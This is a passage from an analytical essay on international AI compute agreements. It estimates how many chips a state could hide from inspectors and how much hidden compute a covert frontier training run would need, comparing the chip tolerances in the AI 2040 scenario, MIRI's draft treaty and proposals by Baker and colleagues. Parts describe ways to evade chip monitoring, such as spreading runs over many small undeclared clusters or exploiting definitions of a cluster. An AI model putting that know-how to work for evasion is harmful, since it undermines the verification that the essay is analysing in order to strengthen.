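If large projects are easier to find, those that stay hidden will tend to be small. Suppose that projects of 500,000, 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100e are equally likely at the start, and that their chances of staying hidden are 60%, 30% and 10%. The median at the start is 1.5 million H100e, but 60% of the projects that stay hidden have 500,000. A scenario also has to use a single number, and 0.25% is well inside the paper's interval.

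According to the paper, inspectors would very likely detect even a covert project with 500,000 H100e. By 2040 in the scenario, better technology, including reliable lie detectors, has made both sides very confident that no covert project exists.

One reader asked why the covert project in this branch needs more than ten years to reach superintelligence, when the leading companies would have been only about a year away without a deal. The AI Futures Project replied that, without a deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research, 200 times the computing capacity of the covert project.

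The covert project would still benefit from outside research, because the plan requires companies to publish theirs. The plan's goal is therefore for most progress to come from adding chips, since the covert project could use published ideas but not new chips in monitored data centres. If someone discovered a much more efficient way to train AI, the covert project could use it and would need less time than the branch assumes.

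### Objections and replies

Another reader pointed out that GPUs probably wear out after about five years of use, which would hurt a covert project that couldn't replace them. If 15% of the project's remaining chips failed each year, 500,000 H100e would shrink to under 100,000 after ten years. This failure rate is only illustrative, as good data on how long chips last are scarce. A project with careful engineers and a store of spare parts might lose far fewer.

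The same reader doubted that either government would attempt a covert project, because leaders would sign such a deal only if they were afraid of AI. The reader also put the chance that espionage would expose one at more than 70%. Someone else replied that fear would lead both countries to negotiate a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it because it could gain power from a stronger AI. The 0.1–1.4% estimate describes what a government could obtain if it tried, so leaders' sincerity would make an attempt less likely without reducing the number of chips it would yield.

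A third reader worried more about steady, deniable cheating after the agreement starts than about a single large diversion. The estimate covers only the hidden stock on the first day. Suppose 0.1% of new chips then leaked past inspectors each year. As production grew and the original chips made up less of the total stock, the leaked share of that stock would settle near 0.1%. In a year when the world added 200 million H100e, 200,000 H100e would leak.

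This reader also quoted the plan as seeking "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". That seems to contradict an estimate that up to 1.4% is hidden, unless the goal covers only declared chips. The goal is practical for declared chips. By the sampling formula, about 9,200 random checks would give 99.99% confidence of finding at least one missing chip if 0.1% were absent.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes. Each country could destroy much of the other's AI computing capacity, and this threat is supposed to deter cheating. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. A violation of an AI agreement would produce no comparable signal, and experts might argue for months about what the evidence meant.

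Hidden chips would raise this problem because a gap like Megaspeed's could be the first sign of a covert project or, as Nvidia says, hardware in another warehouse. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none, and that he would welcome an improved design. He may be right about the plan as a whole, but his reply leaves open how much evidence would justify a response. The estimate depends on that threshold, because China could hide more chips if the United States waited for conclusive proof.

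Others questioned whether 1.5 million H100e is a small amount. One reader noted that, by a common estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second. An H100 can do about two petaFLOP of 8-bit arithmetic per second, so the median hidden stock would have the raw speed of about 3 million brains. If someone discovered how to use chips as efficiently as a brain, the project might not need frontier-scale computing. The authors replied that sudden advances requiring far less computing power than the leading projects use have been rare.

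### How hidden chips limit monitoring

An agreement could allow monitored chips to run finished models but make training new ones on them very slow. For example, inspectors might limit the speed of the data links between racks of chips, because training normally requires the racks to exchange large amounts of data. Hidden chips would have no such limits, so they would still provide some training capacity however well the restrictions worked.

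Let u be the hidden share of the world's capacity, and suppose that monitoring makes training on all other chips s times slower. The hidden chips contribute u at full speed. The monitored chips make up 1 − u of the total but do only 1/s as much training. As a share of the capacity that would be available without an agreement, what remains is

u + (1 − u)/s

The table shows the result when monitoring slows training a thousandfold (s = 1,000). The first two rows use the ends of the *AI 2040* interval, and 3% is close to the smuggled share at the end of 2025.

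| Hidden share (u) | Contribution of monitored chips | Remaining training capacity | Overall slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 500-fold |
| 1.4% | 0.10% | 1.50% | 67-fold |
| 3% | 0.10% | 3.10% | 32-fold |

If 0.1% of chips are hidden, they contribute as much training compute as the monitored chips. If 1.4% are hidden, they provide 93% of the remaining training compute. In that case, completely halting training on monitored chips would raise the overall slowdown only from 67-fold to 71-fold, while halving the number of hidden chips would raise it to 125-fold.

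Hidden chips and restricted chips contribute equally to the remaining capacity when the slowdown s is about 1/u, where u is the fraction of chips hidden. With 1.4% hidden, that is a slowdown of about 70 times. Beyond that point, even perfect restrictions could at most halve the remaining capacity. Parties that expected to miss 1.4% of chips would therefore have little reason to impose a thousandfold slowdown on the rest.

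Even a 70-fold slowdown might be difficult to achieve, however. Suppose inspectors let each rack send only 10 megabytes per second. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day to send. But the SparseLoCo training method sends updates only every 30 steps and compresses them about 146-fold. At ten seconds per step, each rack would spend 5 minutes computing and around 46 minutes sending its update, so training would be only about ten times slower. Developers have used the method for a model far below frontier size, with about 20 groups of machines, so it may work less well with the thousands that a frontier run would need.

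If s were only 10, the remaining capacity would be 10.1% with 0.1% of chips hidden and 12.7% with 3% hidden. Finding hidden chips would then make little difference to the world total, because monitored chips would provide most of the illicit training capacity.

But a single cheating government could not use the whole world's monitored chips. If China hid 1.4% of the world's capacity and declared another 7.6%, a tenfold slowdown would reduce its declared chips' training capacity to 0.76% of the world's. Its hidden chips would then provide nearly two thirds of its total training capacity. With a thousandfold slowdown, they would provide more than 99%.

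## How much hidden compute a covert frontier run would need

Estimates of how many chips a state could hide range from 10,000 to nearly 3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). To judge whether that is enough for a covert frontier run (a secret training run as large as the biggest declared ones), inspectors need to convert the run's FLOP into a number of chips.

### Chips per run

The number of chips a run needs is

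chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume 40%. An H100's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training in which each number takes up 16 bits. There are about 15.6 million seconds in 180 days, so in that time one H100 can do

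9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1.56 × 10^7 ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Berg and Ho estimate that xAI's Grok 3 took around 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. By the formula, this would have taken 117 days on the 100,000 H100s that xAI used, which is plausible.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). That is about twice as much as Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, and almost 50 times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

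OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for Astra's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) attributes that number to an OpenAI research executive. The number fits Bhatia's total if the GPUs were Nvidia B200s, since 100,000 B200s would take about 130 days to do 10^27 FLOP. The same number of H100s would take more than nine months.

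Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier, and he credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. The totals include the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

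The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov guessed that training Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next large run would take about 1.5 × 10^27. Companies usually keep such totals secret, so a run larger than Astra's may already exist.

| Run size (FLOP) | H100s for 180 days | Share of 20 million H100e | Comparable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.0008% | less than half of GPT-3.5 (2022) |
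| 2.1 × 10^25 | 3,400 | 0.02% | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 0.08% | above most Claude models of 2026 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 81,000 | 0.4% | Grok 4 (2025) |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 0.8% | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
| 10^28 | 1.6 million | 8% | none known |

A covert project would therefore need about 160,000 H100s to match the largest run of 2026, though one as efficient as Anthropic might build a model near the frontier with fewer than 16,000. The smaller number is less than a tenth of 200,000 H100e, the low end of *AI 2040*'s interval for how much compute China could hide. It is also within the range of sizes for a single hidden site that *How to Catch a GPU* says inspectors could not fully rule out.

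backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking chips, since *AI 2040*'s plan to publish algorithms assumes that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. By his guess, even a developer with the newest training methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match its successors. That is a fair objection to the idea that any small cluster will do, but 10^26 FLOP is still only 16,000 H100s for six months.

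### Run length, precision and utilization

The formula's other inputs can change the answer a good deal. The table varies them for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

| Length | Precision | Utilization | H100s | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 16-bit | 40% | 160,000 | 0.8% |
| 90 days | 16-bit | 40% | 330,000 | 1.6% |
| 365 days | 16-bit | 40% | 80,000 | 0.4% |
| 180 days | 8-bit | 40% | 81,000 | 0.4% |
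| 180 days | 16-bit | 15% | 430,000 | 2.2% |
| 365 days | 8-bit | 40% | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 16-bit | 15% | 870,000 | 4.3% |

Companies have been making their frontier runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. One reason is presumably that a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. A covert project with no access to new chips would have less to gain by waiting, so it might accept a run of a year or more. A two-year run of 10^27 FLOP would need only 40,000 H100s, even at 16-bit precision, although the model might be out of date when it was finished.

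Training at 8-bit precision saves chips because an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but we can't yet assume that developers will use it. Denain and Wu (2026) examined two Chinese companies' models in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found only one that its developer said was trained in 8-bit.

Precision also affects how much training an H100e can do, because the unit counts 8-bit operations. Most chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, but Nesov notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. Rubins that count as 100,000 H100e would therefore do only as much 16-bit training as 45,000 H100s. An inspectorate would be wise to assume that a cheat can train in 8-bit, since newer chips favour that format.

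Utilization is harder to predict. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, which has slower links. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, they assume two much lower ranges, 5–20% and 1–10%. Utilization is lower in this stage because the model has to generate many answers, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

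If a fifth of the 10^27 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest ran at 40%, the project would need 260,000 H100s instead of 160,000, and reinforcement learning would take up half of the chips' time. As developers shift more of their training to reinforcement learning, a run's FLOP total will become a less reliable guide to how many chips it requires.

### From one run to a whole programme

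Developers use a great deal of compute before a model's final training run. They test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models.

Denain and Wu compared this with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs made up less than half of the spending at each of the three companies.

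A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 29 million H100-days (160,000 chips for 180 days). The table shows how large a programme with one such run would be if it had the same proportions as each company.

| Company | Final runs' share of spending | H100s for a one-year programme | H100s for a two-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 830,000 | 420,000 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 650,000 | 330,000 |
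| MiniMax | 22.6% | 350,000 | 180,000 |

Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP, because chips tend to sit idle more often during research. Spending is the better guide for counting hidden chips, because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, and a cheating state would have to hide its idle chips too.

On these figures, a programme needs 4 to 10 times the chip time of its final run. A covert programme might need less, because it could learn from published research which ideas work. It could also train on the output of other companies' models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

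MiniMax's higher share would fit that explanation, but the evidence is weak. About 40% of its estimated training spending went on a single video model, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's, though this is a lower bound because the calculation still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai was also following the leaders, yet its share was close to OpenAI's.

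A covert programme could save more compute by starting from someone else's published pretrained model and doing only the later stages of training itself. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability without changing pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Inspectors who looked only for large pretraining runs would miss such a programme.

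Inference adds to the total if a secret project's purpose is to have AI systems do AI research, because the chips running those systems can't train the next model at the same time. Such a project has no customers to serve, but the three companies' research budgets don't include serving customers either.

The three companies' figures cover 2024 and most of 2025, before the latest growth in reinforcement learning. Negotiators should be able to revise them with newer data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Anthropic has also begun to report how it allocates its own capacity, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

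### What the smuggled chips could train

Smugglers had moved an estimated 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. At 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP per H100e over 180 days, this hardware could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for four runs the size of Astra's. The 90% interval for smuggling, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, corresponds to 1.8 × 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

No one could do this with those chips, because they are scattered among many owners. The calculation assumes that a single organization holds all of them, that they all work, and that they spend six months on one job at 40% utilization. The investment documents that Bloomberg reviewed described plans for 115,000 restricted chips in 39 data centres, or about 3,000 in each. If those were all H100s, an average site could do less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, slightly less than GPT-4 required.

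Smuggled chips also come in several generations. A B200 does about seven times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100, so if a developer gives both the same amount of work, the B200 will be idle most of the time. The developer can divide the work unevenly, but differences in memory and links make that hard to do well. Many of the chips are presumably already running services for their owners' customers.

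Blablová and Rahman (2025) make a similar argument about Huawei's Ascend chips in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They calculate that the chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations in a year. That total seems to assume every chip runs at peak speed all year. At 40% utilization for 180 days, it falls to 2 × 10^27, still twice Astra's total.

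Blablová and Rahman nevertheless doubted that the Ascends were enough to build leading models. Dozens of developers share the chips, much of the capacity is used for inference, and large Ascend clusters have had poor utilization. Huawei's software is also unreliable, and the training runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips each. In tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the 910C achieved about 60% of an H100's performance, although its specifications imply 76%.

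These discounts multiply. If a government could bring together 40% of the smuggled capacity and achieve 25% utilization, the 4 × 10^27 FLOP would fall to about 10^27, enough for one run the size of Astra's and no experiments. Both percentages are guesses, but even much lower ones would leave enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

A government could reduce the first problem by taking chips from their owners. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the private computing capacity of the United States would provide 4 or 5 times the compute of the largest project. The gain might be larger in China, where the chips are spread across more developers. But seizing chips from dozens of companies would interrupt their services and create many witnesses.

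A country planning a covert run would do better to divert new chips of a single model before they reached private owners than to rely on smuggled chips. A reserve of 160,000 identical chips in a few places would probably be more useful for training than 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips. Inspectors who knew only the total number of unaccounted chips would rate the smuggled stock as about four times the threat.

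### Training across several sites

A covert project could spread its chips across several buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Companies have commercial reasons to get better at training across sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system will need 9 gigawatts of power by June 2030 if growth continues, more than any existing industrial site uses, and suggests that developers may spread their runs over several locations.

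Those companies link a few very large clusters that they equipped for the purpose. There is much less evidence about linking dozens of small sites, which would be easier to hide, and runs on widely scattered machines have so far been tiny.

With Scher and Thiergart's sites of 5,000 H100s and their 30% cost penalty, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 210,000 H100s at 42 sites, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 21,000 at five sites. If each site had an independent 1% chance of being discovered per year, there would be a 66% chance that all 42 stayed hidden for a year and a 95% chance that all five did. A search for buildings is therefore less likely to find the smaller run, so detecting it depends more on chip tracking.

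### When the stock and the frontier grow at different rates

A tolerance fixed as a share of the installed base allows more hidden chips each year, but the largest runs are growing too. The number of frontier-size runs that a given share could carry out in 180 days is

share × installed base × 6.2 × 10^21 ÷ FLOP in the largest run

With a stock of about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and a largest run of 10^27 FLOP, 1% of the stock is 500,000 H100e, enough for about three such runs. After that, the number of largest runs that 1% could support depends on whether the stock or the size of the largest run grows faster.

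Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, while chip sales grow 2.5-fold. If the installed base also grew 2.5-fold a year, the fraction of a frontier run that a fixed share of it could complete would halve each year. But growth in the largest known run seems to have slowed. Grok 4 and Astra were released fourteen months apart, and at fivefold yearly growth the largest run would have reached 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Astra's training used less than a third of that, which implies growth of only about 1.8-fold a year. This compares only two models, and companies may have done larger runs in private.

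Developers may also struggle to return to the old trend. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and they can't get much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their computing capacity faster than the world total has grown, but Epoch AI expects the top companies' growth to depend more directly on chip production once they use a much larger share of the world's chips.

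The table starts from the end of 2026 and assumes the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year for three years, to about 780 million H100e. The hidden 1% would then be 7.8 million H100e.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Largest run after three years (FLOP) | H100s for 180 days | Such runs the hidden 1% could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.3 × 10^29 | 20 million | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^28 | 2.5 million | 3 |
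| 1.8-fold | 5.8 × 10^27 | 950,000 | 8 |
| none | 10^27 | 160,000 | 48 |

The last row matters most because a working treaty would stop the largest permitted runs from growing. If chip production continued for other uses, such as running finished models, the same unaccounted 1% would be enough for 48 frontier-size runs after three years, up from three. To keep hidden capacity below one run, inspectors would have to reduce the unaccounted share from 0.3% to 0.02% over that period. Limiting chip production as well would ease this problem, but at a high economic cost.

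A training run of a fixed size quickly becomes small relative to what large declared sites can do. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-size runs a month in December 2025. At that rate it could match Astra's total compute in about two months. Lee expects a sister site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027, or almost five the size of Astra's.

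Faster chips also reduce the number that a state would have to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips with a combined speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which would make each chip about as fast as ten H100s. A covert project could then do a run of 10^27 FLOP in 180 days with about 16,000 chips instead of 160,000 H100s. The newer chips would draw about 73 megawatts, compared with about 240 for the H100s if they used as much power per chip as xAI's Colossus. Better training methods would further reduce the chips and power needed to train a model of the same ability.

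## What published proposals tolerate, stated or implied

A covert training run as large as the biggest of 2026 needs about 160,000 H100s, or 0.8% of the stock at the end of 2025. An agreement meant to prevent such a run would have to keep any one government's hidden chips below that number. The most detailed proposals mostly describe in words rather than numbers how many unaccounted-for chips are acceptable. A reader can estimate the number from the rules on which chip clusters owners must declare and how large a training run they may do.

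### Phrases in place of numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The goal of its article on consolidating chips is to bring "the vast majority of AI chips" into monitored facilities. An appendix describes a sustained effort to ensure that "no significant number of existing chips" stays outside them. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the parties would start by locating "a very large percentage of existing AI chips".

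These phrases could allow very different numbers of missing chips. With a stock of 20 million H100e, locating 95% would leave 1 million missing, enough for six training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 180 days. Locating 99.9% would leave 20,000 missing, which would need about four years for one such run. The MIRI researchers argue that inspectors should worry about "the absolute number of unmonitored chips" as well as the share, which is why they favor tracking down old chips instead of waiting for new ones to outnumber them.

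Baker (2023) wanted inspectors to verify that "not many" cutting-edge chips were at undeclared locations. His estimate of inspection costs suggests how many he meant. To work out how many chips inspectors would have to examine, he assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that inspectors should have a 90% chance of detecting it. He did not propose these numbers as limits. In a year, 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could do between 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The low end is a little more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, and the high end is a little more than Astra took.

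Baker and colleagues focus on uses of "thousands" of chips, but write that a much higher threshold, such as hundreds of thousands, may be practical because frontier projects were already approaching that size. They also accept that sensors attached to data centres would be imprecise, and write that such sensors are best suited to situations where it doesn't matter much if "a relatively small fraction of compute use is undeclared".

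Even a small fraction can be a lot of computing. The United States has about 72% of the world's capacity, or 14.4 million of the 20 million H100e. If inspectors had located every US chip but could not explain what 1% of that capacity was doing, the unexplained part would be 144,000 H100e, nearly enough for a run the size of Astra's.

Scher and Thiergart describe a test that would set a numerical limit on unverified chip-hours once negotiators have chosen a cap on training. A data centre's owner would have to show that it had too few unverified chip-hours for a banned training run. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 690 million H100-hours, and a run of 10^24 takes about 690,000. Inspectors could apply the same test to a whole country by adding the hours that its missing chips could have run.

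*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) makes pessimistic assumptions so that its methods would also work in easier conditions. It assumes that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing a given ability requires. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too, and a harmless gap might become dangerous within a year. The paper concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort.

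### MIRI's limits converted into chips

MIRI's draft sets precise limits but describes them as best guesses. Any cluster with more than 16 H100e must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would exceed the limit by accident. It is easier to exceed with newer chips, since a single server with eight B200s is over the limit.

The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. For models that already existed when the agreement began, it bans further training above 10^23. (It measures H100e by 16-bit speed instead of 8-bit speed, which makes little difference for most current chips.)

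The declaration rule alone implies a tolerance of 16 H100e, or 0.00008% of the stock. The MIRI researchers chose that number partly because of the training cap. They calculate that 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider somewhat impractical.

The training cap converts to a slightly larger number of chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 180 days takes 160 H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, or 65 at the higher efficiency MIRI assumes. To rule out a secret run of this size, inspectors would have to locate more than 99.999% of the world's capacity.

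Nothing in the record of smuggling or audits suggests that monitoring could keep the number of unaccounted-for chips as low as the cap implies. One of the researchers behind the draft guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, about 60 to 3,000 times as many as the cap implies. The draft estimates that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

Chip accounting does even less to enforce the limit on retraining older models. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could lawfully keep at an undeclared site, would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Even if inspectors found every cluster that owners must declare, they would learn of such a run only if the owner disclosed it or someone tipped them off.

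The training cap also explains the timetable in the draft's appendix, under which inspectors register each cluster at about the time it could complete a banned run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and inspectors would register larger clusters by day 10. A cluster of 100 would take 117 days, and the deadline for anything larger is day 100. Inspectors have until the second year to register clusters of 16 to 100. Under the main text, however, governments have only 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e, so the appendix seems to allow for some small clusters still being missing more than a year after the legal deadline.

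### Why small clusters add up

A limit on the size of each cluster does not limit the total computing capacity of all the small clusters. If 12,500 owners each kept 16 H100e, they would together have 200,000 H100e outside monitoring without anyone exceeding the limit. One government might secretly control all the clusters and make them work together.

The timetable has the same weakness, because it compares each cluster with the training cap separately. Inspectors would have until day 100 to register a cluster of 900 H100s, but ten such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in just over a day.

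The draft does forbid this, because it treats chips networked to work on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are. But an inspector who found one small site might see nothing illegal there, and its owner could deny any connection with the others. MIRI calls this a loophole and has changed the definition to narrow it. A cluster must now also be declared if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's simulations, this change nearly doubles the cost of a covert frontier-scale run on undeclared small clusters and requires five times as many sites. The draft still sets no limit on the total number of chips that may lawfully stay outside monitoring.

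Baker and colleagues define a cluster by who controls it, so the limit applies to all of an actor's chips, wherever they are. This comes closer to the real danger, but inspectors would have to find out who controlled each site, and a government that wanted to hide a network would presumably put the sites in different names.

Baker and colleagues also point out that violations of different kinds can add up. Suppose a dangerous run takes 4,000 chips, and inspectors can reliably detect 4,000 hidden chips or 4,000 declared chips doing undeclared work. A government could use 2,000 of each and escape both checks. They suggest leaving a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the amount needed for a dangerous run.

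Negotiators could also cap the total capacity that each country may leave in small undeclared clusters. Inspectors could estimate that capacity from sales records. The draft now asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips in small quantities.

### Comparing the tolerances

The table compares these amounts with the estimates of hidden and smuggled chips and with what a frontier run requires. Runs last 180 days, except that Baker's violation lasts a year. The row for *AI 2040* applies the scenario's shares to today's stock. The stock and the amounts in the scenario itself are ten times larger.

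| Amount | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Largest undeclared cluster in MIRI's draft | 16 | 0.00008% |
| Run at the draft's training cap (10^24 FLOP) | 160 | 0.0008% |
| "Thousands" of chips (Baker and colleagues) | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.005% to 0.05% |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 0.08% |
| Serious violation (Baker) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Chips China could hide (*AI 2040*) | 20,000 to 280,000 | 0.1% to 1.4% |
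| Run of 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 0.8% |
| Two-year programme with one run of 10^27 FLOP | 180,000 to 420,000 | 0.9% to 2.1% |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.5% to 8% |

In the worst case, one government holds all the missing chips, and a gap of 0.1% would give it 20,000 H100e. In 180 days, it could do 125 training runs at MIRI's cap or one run of just over 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size exceeds the threshold of Baker and colleagues and falls within Baker's range for a serious violation. Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*, would still work, because in its scenario a Chinese project with 0.25% of the world's capacity still needs more than ten years to reach superintelligence.

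MIRI's draft might also achieve its purpose despite a gap of 0.1%, even though the government could easily exceed the cap. The researchers set the cap below the level they expected to be dangerous, to allow for better algorithms. By the end of 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken three times as much computing as the cap allows. If superintelligence required far more than 10^26 FLOP, a government with 20,000 H100e could violate the agreement many times without coming close to building superintelligence. But the researchers stress that nobody knows how much computing it would require.

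With a gap of 1%, or 200,000 H100e, the government could match Astra's training run in less than five months. That would defeat any proposal meant to prevent covert frontier runs. Plan A might still work, since 1% is within its estimate of what China could hide, but the margin would be much thinner. The research capacity the scenario expects without a deal is 200 times that of its covert project, but only 50 times that of one with 200,000 H100e.

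A gap of 3% is more than twice the top of Plan A's interval and would reduce that ratio to about 17. The government would have 600,000 H100e, enough for a two-year programme with the same proportions as OpenAI's research spending. That is close to the median estimate of what smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025, although those chips are scattered among many owners. None of the proposals would clearly still work with a gap this large.

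### Halt or managed slowdown

MIRI's draft would halt development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Plan A would let declared projects continue slowly under inspection. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which could tolerate more hidden chips.

Under a halt, a hidden project has a fixed target. A government with 20,000 H100e would need about four years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which is the same scale as Astra and a thousand times the cap that would still bind everyone else. If 15% of its remaining chips failed each year, the run would take about six years. Either period is short compared with a halt of several decades. The MIRI researchers write that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

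With better algorithms, the same number of chips would take less time to reach a given ability. If the computing needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the number of H100s needed to match Astra in 180 days will fall from 160,000 to about 6,000 after three years and about 660 after five. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink to fewer than two H100s after two years to give the same protection. MIRI's *Summary* expects states to widen their definition of AI hardware as algorithms improve.

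For this reason, the draft also bans research into more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI. The researchers worry about sudden advances as well as gradual ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing required by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. They think the ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. But a covert project could employ some of them and would not have to publish their findings.

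Under the draft, the council that runs the agreement could also limit annual chip production, allowing enough to replace ageing chips and modestly expand approved uses. That would stop a fixed unaccounted share from becoming an ever larger number of chips.

Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations of a given size indefinitely, because chips become faster and more plentiful while algorithms improve. They think governments should use verification to monitor frontier AI, so they can prepare defences before new abilities spread. Restrictions on manufacturing and expensive algorithm experiments could buy more time, but with serious drawbacks. MIRI's draft includes both kinds of restriction, but its writers doubt that good defences will exist against every AI-enabled threat, with biological weapons as a possible example. Someone who shares that doubt has more reason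 both to accept the drawbacks of a halt and to fear a small hidden project.

Under Plan A, declared projects would keep advancing, mostly by adding chips, which a covert project could not easily do. A covert project that might eventually overtake them under a halt would stay behind for much longer with the same share of hidden chips. A managed slowdown can therefore tolerate more hidden chips than a halt can, as long as the deal holds.

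The objection is that the deal might collapse. Each government could then use its declared chips to race, and there would be far more of them than hidden ones. Finding every hidden chip would not reduce this danger. Suppose China still had 9% of the world's capacity when the stock reached 200 million H100e. Its 18 million H100e would be 36 times the capacity of the scenario's covert project. At 40% utilization, they could in principle do a run of 10^27 FLOP in less than two days, compared with 58 days for the covert project.

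A halt that leaves the chips in place has the same problem, as the MIRI researchers acknowledge. Their draft lets owners keep running existing models, so a country that abandoned the agreement would already have a large stock of chips. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive plan to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The problem would probably be worse under Plan A, because its declared projects would be closer to superintelligence when a race began.

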